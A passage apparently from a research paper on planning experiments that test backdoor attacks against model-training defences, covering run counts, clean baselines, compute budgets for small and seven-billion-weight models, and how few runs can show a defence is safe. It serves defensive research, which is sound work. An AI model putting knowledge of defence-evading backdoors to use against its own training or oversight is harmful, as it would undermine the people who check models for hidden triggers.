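Meeting the whole list is practical for small models. Suppose a lab uses one image task and three text tasks, with three triggers for each. It tests plain averaging and three defences, and runs each combination five times, which takes 240 runs with an attack. Clean models for comparison need only 80 more runs, because the lab can test each one with every trigger. Attacks designed for the three defences add 180, for a total of 500.

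Yoo and Kwak's runs took up to half an hour on four graphics cards. At half an hour each, 500 runs would take a little over ten days, not counting tuning. If we assume that a run with a seven-billion-weight model takes 12 hours, the same experiment would take 250 days.

A lab with less computing power could keep one image task, one text task, two triggers, plain averaging and one defence. With five repeats, clean models and an attack designed for the defence, this comes to 80 runs, or 40 days at 12 hours per run. Cutting tasks and defences would be better than leaving out the clean models, because the results are hard to interpret without clean models. The lab can also save time by starting all runs from the same trained model, although this hides any variation between differently trained ones.

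Small tests are good for comparing two attacks on the same task or finding out why a backdoor lasts. For example, using small models for the trigger-word frequency test proposed earlier could reveal more about durability than one expensive run on a large model.

They are also better at showing that a defence can fail than that it is safe. One convincing success by a realistic attacker shows a weakness. But if a defence stops the attack in all five runs, then at the usual 95% confidence level, the true chance of failure per run could still be as high as 45%. After 20 successful runs, it could still be as high as 14%.
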